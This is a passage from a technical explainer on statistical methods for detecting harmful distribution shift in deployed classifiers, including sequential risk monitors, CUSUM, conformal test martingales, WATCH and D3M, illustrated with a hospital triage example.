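Podkopaev and Ramdas build their monitor from two such bounds. The operator first chooses a loss to track, which must be bounded (the error rate qualifies), a tolerance ε for acceptable worsening, and a total false-alarm risk δ. From the labelled test sample taken before deployment, the operator computes an upper bound U on the old risk that may fail with probability δ/2. This calculation happens once, so an ordinary bound is enough. After each new labelled case t, the operator updates an anytime-valid lower bound Lₜ on the risk since deployment, which may ever fail with probability δ/2. The alarm sounds when

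Lₜ > U + ε.

For the hospital, 80 errors in 2,000 cases give a U of about 5% at δ = 0.05. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the new error exceeds 7%. The hospital could also skip U and set a fixed limit of 7%, which Podkopaev and Ramdas allow.

They prove that if the risk since deployment never exceeds the old risk by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. A false alarm requires either that U is below the true old risk or that Lₜ is at some time above the true new risk, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to at most δ.

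The 5% therefore covers the whole life of the monitor, including chance error in the original test. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often harmful drift occurs, so it need not be 95%. The theorem does not limit how many harmful changes go unnoticed, and even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety. A lower bound of 3% is as consistent with a true error of 12% as with one of 3%, so justifying continued operation would require an upper bound.

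The theorem still holds if the data keep drifting. The monitor then tracks the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all cases since deployment. This average can stay below 7% even when the expected loss on recent cases is higher, so the simple bet against 7% no longer suffices. Podkopaev and Ramdas switch to a bound that allows the mean to move but is somewhat slower when few cases have arrived. The cases must still be independent, and the labelled ones must represent the rest. If the hospital learns outcomes only for the patients it admits, it monitors the error only for those patients.

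The tolerance lets the monitor ignore benign drift. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones and set the tolerance at 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only translation (moving the digit within the image) was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they set the tolerance at 5 points and monitored prediction sets for photographs. The sets were designed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. Light and moderate fog did not consistently hurt coverage, but the densest fog did.

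The comparison test checked whether the data were still exchangeable, using scores that reflected the model's performance. It behaved much the same under slow harmless drift as under slow harmful drift. Its evidence for a change could also shrink over time, because the shifted data became part of its baseline. A monitor with a fixed benchmark from before deployment avoids that problem.

### How a long quiet period hides a jump

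The running risk has a serious weakness as a thing to monitor. Suppose the classifier has handled 10,000 patients at an error rate of 4%, which makes 400 errors, and the rate then jumps to 11.2%. After n further cases the average is

(400 + 0.112n) / (10,000 + n),

and it reaches 7% only when n = 300/0.042, or about 7,100. By then the classifier has made 800 further errors, compared with the 286 it would have made at the old rate. This calculation leaves out statistical noise altogether. A real monitor needs still more cases, because the lower bound lies below the average.

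The delay is proportional to the quiet period, with every 100 uneventful cases adding 71 cases to the delay. The longer a system has worked well, the longer its failure stays hidden. The theorem still holds, because the average since deployment is below 7% throughout the delay, but that average is a poor measure of how well the classifier performs on current patients.

CUSUM avoids the problem by never letting the sum fall below zero. Without that floor, the sum would have dropped to about −300 over the 10,000 quiet cases and then needed the same 7,100 cases to climb back. DDM has a milder form of the weakness because it also averages over the whole past. Ignoring noise, it would detect the hospital's jump after about 270 cases if 2,000 quiet cases came before it, and after about 570 if 10,000 did. A variant called RDDM discards outdated cases, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*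 (2026) reports that it finds more drifts than DDM, and earlier.

### Starting new tests over time

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general remedy. The operator starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. One of these tests begins exactly at the change, so the cases before the change don't delay it.

With an endless supply of new tests, however, a false alarm is practically bound to happen eventually, so the operator can limit only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one. Lorden showed in 1971 that if each test has a false-alarm risk of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. The usual 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases. If the hospital wants an average of at least 100,000, it has to set δ at 0.00001 and sound the alarm only when a stake grows to 100,000. A bet that starts at the jump to 11.2% reaches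 100,000 after about 990 cases.

The hospital needs to track only the largest of the thousands of stakes, replacing it with a new stake of 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of this stake is a running sum with a floor at zero, which is equivalent to a CUSUM with k at about 0.09 and h at about 22. Its guarantee holds for any old error rate up to 7%, whereas the guarantee for the CUSUM with k = 0.07 and h = 10 depended heavily on the old error rate, which is unknown.

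| Method | Cases to alarm after 2,000 quiet ones | After 10,000 quiet ones | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.07, h = 10 | 240 | 240 | at least 58,000 cases apart on average, if the old rate is 4% |
| DDM | 270 | 570 | none over repeated checks |
| Running average above 7% | at least 1,430 | at least 7,100 | at most 5% chance of ever having one |
| Bets restarted at every case | 990 | 990 | at least 100,000 cases apart on average, for any rate up to 7% |

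The delays assume a jump from 4% to 11.2% and ignore chance variation. The running average looks bad here mainly because it covers the whole period since deployment. It would be the right quantity if the hospital cared about total harm over that period, perhaps to settle a contract. Restarted tests are clearly better for deciding whether to trust the classifier tomorrow.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a version for operators who must learn the old error rate from the same stream. At each step, the method computes one confidence interval from the data in the order it arrived and another from the data in reverse, starting with the newest case. If nothing has changed, both intervals should contain the same true value, so the method raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. To detect harmful drift, it compares an upper bound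 from the forward pass with a lower bound from the backward pass.

With the forward reading alone, the bound on the delay grows roughly with the square root of the quiet period once that period is long. With the backward reading added, the bound on the average delay no longer grows with the quiet period, and false alarms are on average at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 cases apart, where α is the error probability of each interval. In one simulated run, the mean of noisy measurements rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 cases, and the alarm came 464 cases later. The method needs some quiet data first, because nobody can distinguish a change immediately after the first case from no change at all. It also takes more computing, because each new case needs a new backward interval.

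*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses bets, but tracks the risk at each moment instead of its average since deployment. According to the paper, the method can guarantee little about the future without extra assumptions about where a shift comes from or how fast it grows. A monitor can establish that harm has begun, but a certificate about future risk still needs an allowance for change.

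### Making a few true labels go further

All these delays are measured in labelled cases. With 100 arrivals a day and an outcome for each, the hospital would reach 990 cases in ten days. If senior clinicians have time to establish the true urgency of only one patient in sixteen, it would take more than five months. Any wait for the outcome adds to the delay, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* calls performance monitoring impractical where that wait is long.

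Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining cases and correct its mistakes with the few true labels. Their estimate of the error at each step is

η × (apparent error on unlabelled cases) + average over labelled cases of (true error − η × apparent error).

The apparent error is the error the classifier would have if the second model's labels were correct, and η sets how heavily the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose η = 1 and the second model labels 1,500 of the hospital's cases, disagreeing with the classifier on 9% of them. On 100 other patients, clinicians find that the classifier was wrong about 12, while the second model disagrees with it on 10. The apparent error for these patients is 2 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 9% +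 12% − 10% = 11%.

The correction works on average however bad the second model is, because the model's mistakes are added once and subtracted once. The monitor therefore keeps the false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas without assuming anything about the quality of the machine-made labels. But the clinicians have to pick their cases at random. If they review mainly the difficult ones, the two groups of patients differ and the mistakes no longer cancel.

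The benefit is a less noisy estimate. In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. With the best choice of η, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.8 between true and apparent errors reduces the variance of the estimate by 60%, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 8%. If the machine labels were perfect, the estimate would be as precise as one based on 16 true labels.

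In one experiment, the method monitored an image classifier as noise was gradually added to the pictures. A larger network supplied the machine-made labels. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels did so at about step 800, so the delay fell from about 200 true labels to 160. A third monitor, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), used no true labels and never raised an alarm during the test. In a variant, the classifier's own confidence replaced the larger network, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790. This variant tracked squared loss instead of plain errors, because a classifier checking its own answers would mark them all right and give the monitor no useful information.

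The language-model experiment tracked a small model answering questions from several standard collections. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues mixed in harder questions, chosen because another model had failed on them. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with machine-made labels and about step 530 without them. The choice of labelling model mattered more than whether such labels were used, since the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of the five models compared, which had 3 billion parameters, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

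The telecommunications experiment simulated a base station with 16 antennas receiving signals from one device. The receiver relies on an estimate of the radio channel, which becomes outdated when the signal starts to arrive from a different angle. In each block of transmission, one extra pilot symbol, whose content the receiver knows in advance, served as the true label. The other 32 symbols carried data, and the decoder's output stood in for their labels. Again the prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm earlier on average than the one that used only the pilots. The setting favours the method because true labels from pilots are easy to obtain and arrive at once, unlike a clinician's verdict.

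Poor machine-made labels help little and can do harm. Subtracting one error from another widens the range of possible values at each step from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], and a valid bound has to allow for this. The alarm comes sooner only if the fall in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range. Zhang and colleagues therefore re-estimate η from the previous 60 steps. With an inaccurate labelling model, this adaptive monitor did about as well as true labels alone, while a version with η fixed at 1 could do worse. In the language-model test, the weakest labelling model with a fixed η raised the alarm at step 528 on average, barely sooner than the baseline of 530.

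Drift can also make the labelling model less accurate. A second triage model trained on the hospital's old records may make the same errors on the new patients as the classifier, so the two can agree when both are wrong. The clinicians' labels would still correct the estimate, but the second model would help least with these new patients.

The savings in these experiments were modest, at 40 of 200 true labels for the images and 30 of 250 for the language model. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a 25% risk of a false alarm, five times the hospital's, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. Their monitor still follows the running risk, so after 10,000 quiet cases the hospital's alarm could not sound before the 7,100th new case, even with perfect machine-made labels. To get an earlier alarm, the hospital would have to use the corrected labels in tests that restart. Zhang and colleagues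 cite work by Csillag and others that applies the same kind of correction to detecting change points.

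## Detecting drift without true outcomes

Many operators wait a long time for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and one to three years for consumer loans. Until the labels arrive, an operator can monitor only the inputs and the model's outputs. These can reveal some kinds of drift, but they can't reveal a change in how true outcomes depend on the inputs if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

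### A change that leaves no trace in the inputs

Suppose the hospital records only whether each patient has a fever, and the classifier marks patients with a fever as urgent and everyone else as able to wait. A new virus then makes some patients seriously ill without raising their temperature.

| Input | Share of patients | Urgent before | Urgent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20% | 96% | 96% |
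| No fever | 80% | 4% | 24% |

The classifier's error rate rises from 4% to 20%, but the share of patients with a fever stays at 20%.

Now take any detector that works from inputs alone. It is a rule A that maps a sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₙ to a probability of raising an alarm. Its overall probability of an alarm is

Σ A(x₁, …, xₙ) × P(x₁, …, xₙ),

summed over all possible sequences. The outcomes don't appear in this formula. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, the alarm is equally likely before and after. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the virus. The equality holds for every n, so collecting more patients does not help.

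The argument also covers the classifier's answers, its confidence and its internal representation of a patient, because a fixed model computes all of these from the inputs. It does not cover new information about outcomes. If nurses start moving more "can wait" patients up the queue, the hospital has learned something about who is urgent. Solozobov lists early outcome signals like this one, along with the volume of manual reviews, as substitutes for labels. They avoid the limit because they are partial labels, which give some information about the true outcomes.

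Solozobov tested four label-free measures on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through Lending Club, an online lender. The measures tracked the distributions of the model's inputs, scores and confidence, and the uncertainty of its predictions. When Solozobov changed the outcomes but not the inputs, none of the four measures changed at all in any time window. This mainly checks the set-up, since none of the measures uses outcomes, but it is also a reason not to expect that combining enough indirect measures will make up for missing labels.

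### Comparing old inputs with new ones

Most real changes affect the inputs, and an operator can detect them with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. With one input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases below each value and uses the largest difference between the two sets. With many inputs, an operator can run this test on each one and tighten the significance level to allow for the number of tests, but this will miss changes in the relationships between inputs.

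The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It starts from a similarity between two cases x and y, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ setting what counts as distant. The squared MMD is the average similarity among old cases, plus the average similarity among new cases, minus twice the average similarity between an old and a new case. If the distributions match, these terms cancel apart from chance variation. To judge the remainder, a permutation test pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups many times over, and counts how often a random split gives a distance as large as the real one.

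A permutation test is slow for large samples because every random split compares every case with every other. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) divides the data into batches instead. It measures the distance from each training batch to one batch from a reference period and to one new batch, then runs a t-test on the differences between the two distances. With 5,000 cases per sample in 50 batches of 100, this needs roughly 50,000 times fewer comparisons than a permutation test with 1,000 random splits. In the paper's simulations, batching also detected more drift for a given amount of computing.

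Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases held out of its training, the distributions differ.

These tests detect change, whether or not it does any harm. Suppose the share of women among the hospital's patients rises from 50% to 51%. With 2,000 patients from each period, a test will usually find nothing. With 100,000 from each, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 times. The change is no more harmful in the larger sample, but the test now raises an alarm. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and others of deployed supply-chain models, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but no result mattered in practice.

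One common response is to measure the size of the change instead of its significance. The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into bins and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

and many firms treat a total above 0.2 as drift. If the hospital's new group grows from 1% to 20% of arrivals, the PSI for group membership is 0.61, well over the limit. It is 0.61 whether the classifier gets 2% of these patients wrong or 40%. If the group grows from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08. With a 40% error rate in the group, the overall error has meanwhile risen from 7.6% to 11.2%, and there is no alarm.

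In the Lending Club data, ordinary drift over the years pushed Solozobov's combined severity score to its maximum in the later windows. The score could then show no further deterioration, although the underlying measures still could. The evaluation compared every window with the same early reference period. A more recent reference period would have reduced the problem but made slow drift harder to notice.

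An operator can instead compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent each input. This removes some irrelevant alarms, because the network tends to discard details that don't affect its answers. But it may also discard details that matter. A triage model that learned to ignore recent travel would represent the first carriers of a tropical disease much like other patients.

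### Betting that nothing has changed

Repeating a two-sample test every day raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with any other significance test. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by betting against the hypothesis that the cases are exchangeable, using the same kind of bet that gives an anytime-valid bound on the error rate.

Each new case first gets a conformal p-value. This is the share of cases, counting the new one along with the earlier ones, that score at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. A small p-value marks an unusual case. If the cases are exchangeable and each p-value uses all earlier cases, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

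The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, picks a function that turns the coming p-value into a multiplier. Prinster and colleagues use 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε can be −1, 0 or 1. Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values, with a multiplier of 1.5 − p. A run of mostly unusual patients might go like this:

| Patient | p-value | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
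| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.41 |

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake ever reaching an amount c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching c, which happens with probability q. The expected stake is then at least q × c, but in a fair game it can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/c. A hospital that raises the alarm at a stake of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so while the cases remain exchangeable.

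A stake of 3.41 is therefore weak evidence. If a fifth of patients now come from the new group, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and everyone else's are distributed as before, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.031 per patient. With betting started at the change, the stake reaches 100 after about 150 patients. While nothing changes, the same bet typically loses about 4% of the stake per patient. Practical strategies therefore spread the stake over several bets, including not betting at all, and some are designed to recover quickly when a change comes late.

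Whether a martingale needs labels depends on the score. If the score depends on the true label, as it does for the hospital's prediction sets, the hospital has to wait for that label. The p-values then show whether the model's predictions have become worse or better. If the score is the distance from a patient's inputs to those of the most similar earlier patient, the hospital doesn't need labels. But the bet is then only about the inputs, so it stays fair under the virus in the fever example and can't detect it. Papers call both versions conformal test martingales, so an operator has to check the score to know which kind of drift one can detect.

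Both versions can also raise an alarm when the patient mix changes harmlessly, even if the hospital could easily correct its prediction sets for the new mix.

### WATCH: correcting for mild shifts before raising an alarm

WATCH, a monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore shifts that reweighting can correct. It weights the calibration cases by their density ratios, as in weighted conformal prediction, so the p-value becomes the weighted share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the weights are right and P(Y | X) has not changed, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stake does not tend to grow. If it grows, either P(Y | X) has changed or the weights are wrong.

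WATCH runs two martingales side by side, which together suggest a diagnosis. The first uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance from earlier ones. When its value passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which it uses to estimate density ratios. The main martingale scores the model's predictions against the true labels, using these ratios as weights.

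| Input-only stake | Main stake | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that reweighting can correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

WATCH needs no labels for its input-only martingale and density ratios, but its main martingale needs one for every case it scores. The label-free parts can detect a change in the inputs but cannot show whether the change is harmful. A hospital that waits a month for outcomes would learn at once that its patients had changed, but would have to wait the month to learn whether the change was harmful.

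The diagnosis is also less certain than it looks in the table. A low input-only stake may mean that the inputs have not changed, or that the martingale has not yet accumulated enough evidence of a change. If the patient mix and the meaning of the symptoms change together, as they might in an epidemic, both stakes rise and the rule identifies only the change in patient mix. Retraining on new labelled cases would be sensible either way, but a hospital that looked only for a change in its catchment area could miss the new disease.

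Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a survey of medical spending. They shifted the inputs after 500 of 3,000 test cases in a way that did not lower coverage. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm. WATCH raised none, kept coverage at its 90% target and narrowed the prediction intervals. They also ran a test on photographs brightened to different degrees. When slightly brightened photographs made up just under half of the stream, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At a medium level, with 60% of photographs altered, the WATCH stake rose but stayed below the threshold. WATCH raised an alarm at the most severe level, with 70% altered. The photograph results are averages of only five runs, compared with 200 for the survey.

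For concept drift, they compared average delays with those of the sequential risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, at a 1% false-alarm risk.

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Risk monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 170 | 803 |

All three methods used true labels. WATCH detected drift three to five times as fast as the risk monitor but no faster than the standard martingale, so its advantage over the martingale is that it avoids needless alarms. The gap between WATCH and the risk monitor was much smaller for versions that limit how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the risk monitor.

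The two methods also test different things. The risk monitor raises an alarm only if the sets miss the true label too often. The main martingale in WATCH can also raise an alarm when the sets have become too cautious. In one simulation, the density-ratio estimator was too simple to describe the shift, coverage went up, and WATCH raised an alarm. The alarm gave the operator useful information about the weights, but no patient would have been at greater risk.

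The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, as long as the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues have since withdrawn this claim and added a condition they call bag sufficiency, under which the next case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They found the error while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the paper's theory.

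Their counterexample has three yes/no observations. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third repeats the second, and if they agree, it is another fair toss. Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but the second carries information about the order of the first two tosses, which helps predict the third observation. Betting on a small third p-value whenever the second is below one half earns an average profit of 8.3% on that bet, even though the hypothesis under test is true. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

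The covariate-shift hypothesis in WATCH already assumes that cases are independent, which implies bag sufficiency, so the correction does not affect the experiments. The correction could matter if someone extended the method to an epidemic, where the most recent patients are more informative about the next one than earlier patients are.

The paper's appendix describes another gap, this one between the theorem and the software. The theorem compares each case with all earlier ones, but to save time WATCH stops adding cases to the calibration set once it starts reweighting. All later p-values then share the same calibration scores, so an unlucky calibration set can push them all in one direction. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing a new calibration set for every case, or assuming that the set is large enough to match the true distribution. The hospital's 99 calibration cases hardly justify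 that assumption. In practice the 1% false-alarm limit is approximate and also depends on how well the system estimates the density ratios.

### D3M: using disagreement as a substitute for error

Some methods try to judge harm without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M, based on the idea that several different models can fit the training data about equally well. These models mostly agree on patients like those in the training data, but they have more room to differ on unfamiliar patients, for whom the deployed model may well be wrong.

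Training many separate models would take a lot of compute, so D3M uses one neural network that outputs a probability distribution over the scores of the possible answers. The deployed classifier's answer comes from the average over this distribution, and random draws from it supply alternative answers.

Before deployment, D3M takes a batch of, say, 50 earlier patients who were not in its training data. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed classifier. It repeats this for 1,000 batches and sets the threshold at the rate that only 10% of the batches reach. In use, D3M makes the same calculation for each batch of new patients. If the threshold is 30% and a new batch's highest disagreement rate is 36%, it raises an alarm. D3M needs no labels after training and does not have to keep the training data,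 which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

D3M depends on the assumption that the correct answer for a given input is the same before and after the shift, which rules out concept drift. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, fixed models disagree as often as before, no matter how inaccurate they have become. Solozobov lists disagreement between models as a way to detect concept drift, but this can work only if the inputs also change or someone updates one of the models with new labels.

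Given the assumption, a rise in error implies a rise in disagreement with some alternative. The true labelling rule is such an alternative if the model class contains it. The rule fits the old data perfectly, and if the classifier makes more errors on new patients, the classifier disagrees with the rule more often. D3M may still miss the rise because it samples alternatives instead of searching for the one that disagrees most. It can also fail if the classifier was poor to begin with. The alternatives may then disagree with the classifier so much on old patients that their disagreement on new patients is not unusual. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is little better than the false-alarm rate.

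The opposite inference, from disagreement to error, is much weaker. A lemma by Nguyen and colleagues supports it if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is an upper bound on the alternative model's error on old data. But no real shift can meet this condition, because the probability that two fixed models disagree can't rise by more than κ. With κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.04, the hospital would need a rise of 48 percentage points when at most 20 are possible.

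An alarm from D3M is therefore evidence of unfamiliar inputs on which models of this kind could be wrong. Even if the classifier labels 98% of the new group correctly, the alternatives may still disagree with it and trigger an alarm. This would not be a false alarm under the paper's theorem, which defines a harmful shift by disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues note that with very flexible models, most shifts meet that definition.

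D3M, which uses disagreement as a substitute for true outcomes, was tested on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model trained on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary was applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. In the second, a classifier of everyday photographs was applied to CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers had collected to resemble the old one. In the third, a cancer detector for tissue slides was applied to slides from a different hospital. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

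| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 69% | 99% | 24% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

These figures are the shares of shifted batches that triggered an alarm. The results for photographs favor disagreement most strongly. With 50 cases, a two-sample test based on MMD detected the shift 5% of the time and a classifier trained to separate old from new pictures detected it 4% of the time, both less than the 10% expected from false alarms alone. For heart patients, however, the classifier-based test reached 98%, well above D3M, whose results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

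To get these figures, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data, and discarded the rest. A hospital could apply the same check using data from past patients. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on the shifted data. A hospital can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet, so the detection rates are probably optimistic.

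In a larger test, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients admitted before 2018 and applied it to each half-year through the end of 2021. Accuracy barely fell, and D3M, set to a 5% false-alarm level, seldom raised an alarm. Other methods raised alarms more often. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on data that included patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell as the share of older patients grew, and both D3M and the methods that only compare distributions detected the change. The first result is more impressive because D3M raised few alarms during several years of ordinary change in real hospitals.

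D3M's false-alarm level applies to each batch separately, so a hospital that tests a fresh batch every day at the 10% level should expect a false alarm about every ten days. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts clinicians to determine the true urgency of a few dozen recent patients, but it would be hard to accept if every alarm took the classifier out of use.

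## The delay between a change and its detection

A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but leaves a failing classifier in use for longer. Shekhar and Ramdas describe this trade-off with two quantities. The average run length is the mean number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the mean number of cases between a change and the alarm.

### The price of rarer false alarms

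Lorden's work of 1971 gives an approximation for the shortest delay any detector can guarantee when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL(Q‖P).

Here P is the distribution of the old data, Q is the distribution of the new data, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × ln( Q(x) / P(x) ),

summed over all possible observations x. It measures how much evidence of a change one new observation provides on average, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same.

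Each observation at the hospital is either an error or a correct answer. An error is 2.8 times as likely at the new error rate of 11.2% as at the old rate of 4%, so each error adds ln 2.8, or 1.03, to the evidence. A correct answer is 0.925 times as likely, so it subtracts 0.078. At the new rate, the evidence grows by an average of 0.112 × 1.03 − 0.888 × 0.078, or about 0.046, per case.

A CUSUM can add up these gains and losses, with its usual floor at zero. If its threshold is h, false alarms are on average at least eʰ cases apart. To limit them to one per 10,000 labelled cases, the hospital sets h at ln 10,000, which is 9.2. At an average gain of 0.046 per case, the sum takes about 200 labelled cases to reach h. Because h grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, limiting them to one per 100,000 cases would add only 50 cases to the delay.

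Suppose the classifier now serves several hospitals that together see 1,000 patients a day. Clinicians establish the true urgency of a random 5% of them, and each result takes 30 days. The 200 labelled cases come from four days of patients, and the last of their labels arrives 30 days later, so the alarm sounds 34 days after the change. The classifier makes 72 more errors a day than before, or about 2,450 over those 34 days.

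Most of this delay comes from waiting for results, not from statistics. Labelling every patient would shorten the delay by less than four days, while getting the results ten days sooner would shorten it by the full ten days and prevent 720 errors.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows both error rates in advance, since the evidence from each case depends on them. If the hospital wants protection against false alarms for any pre-change error rate up to 7%, it has to compare 11.2% with 7%. The divergence between those rates is only 0.0116, so the delay rises to about 790 labelled cases, or 46 days, with 3,300 excess errors. Smaller changes also take longer to detect. When the new group makes up 10% of arrivals, the error rate is 7.6%, and even a detector designed for that rate needs about 680 labelled cases.

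### Why monitors slow down after a long quiet period

Some operators want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, not just how often false alarms occur. A detector that keeps this chance to at most 5% has an infinite average run length when the data don't change, because it will probably never raise an alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas proposed a detector of this kind but could not bound its average delay.

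*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) examines why such detectors become slow and how much of the delay is avoidable. Its monitors need no labels. They compute one score for each input, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and bet on that score's rank among other scores, as conformal test martingales do.

Detection is delayed partly because a standard conformal martingale ranks each score among all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the change. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 old scores, and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first new score ranks at the top. After 1,000 new scores, half the pool is new, and the next score ranks on average three quarters of the way up. After 9,000 new scores, the next one ranks on average just above the middle, so the changed data look almost normal.

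Shaer and others avoid this with conditional conformal martingales, which compare every new score with a fixed set of reference scores from before deployment. As in the WATCH software, however, chance error in a fixed set can push all later scores in one direction, and a bettor can make money from this even though nothing has changed. The conditional version therefore charges a tax on every bet. The stake is multiplied by

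1 + κ × ( η(p − ½) − |η|ε ),

where p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, and η, between −1 and 1, is the size and direction of the bet. The tax rate ε allows for chance error in the reference set, and κ = 1/(½ + ε) keeps the stake from becoming negative. For n reference scores, ε can be √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the risk that the allowance is too small.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the tax rate is 0.039. If a fifth of patients come from the new group and their scores all fall in the top fifth of the old range, the average of p rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The bettor's edge is then 0.08, of which 0.041 remains after tax. With only the hospital's 99 calibration cases, the tax rate would be 0.12, which exceeds the edge, so no constant bet could profit from the change. The hospital would need at least 235 reference cases to have any chance of detecting the change this way.

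The two risks also combine. If the alarm threshold allows a 5% risk and the reference set allows a 10% risk, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 14.5%.

The tax makes a late change harder to detect because a bettor who always bets the same amount loses money throughout the quiet period and must first win it back after the change. Liu and colleagues prove that the average delay for such a bettor grows in proportion to the quiet period, unless chance error in the reference set cancels the tax. In the hospital example with 1,000 reference cases, 10,000 quiet patients would mean a delay of at least about 8,900 more patients. A running average of errors has a similar problem, because a long good record hides a jump.

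The method of Shaer and others adjusts its bets and sets small ones to zero, so it largely avoids these losses. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, it had lost very little by the time of the change. It was slow to detect the change mainly because its betting rule had settled near zero and took many cases to move away from it.

### Splitting one stake among many start times

Liu and colleagues divide the initial stake of 1 among many bettors, one for each possible start time. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until its start time, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. Once it starts, a bettor spreads its money over all possible constant bets, and the successful bets come to hold most of that money. This technique, called a universal portfolio, does almost as well as the best constant bet and has no settings to tune.

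These bettors all share one stake, whereas the earlier tests restart at every case with a new stake of 1. If there is no change, the chance that the bettors' total ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, provided the reference set is within its allowance.

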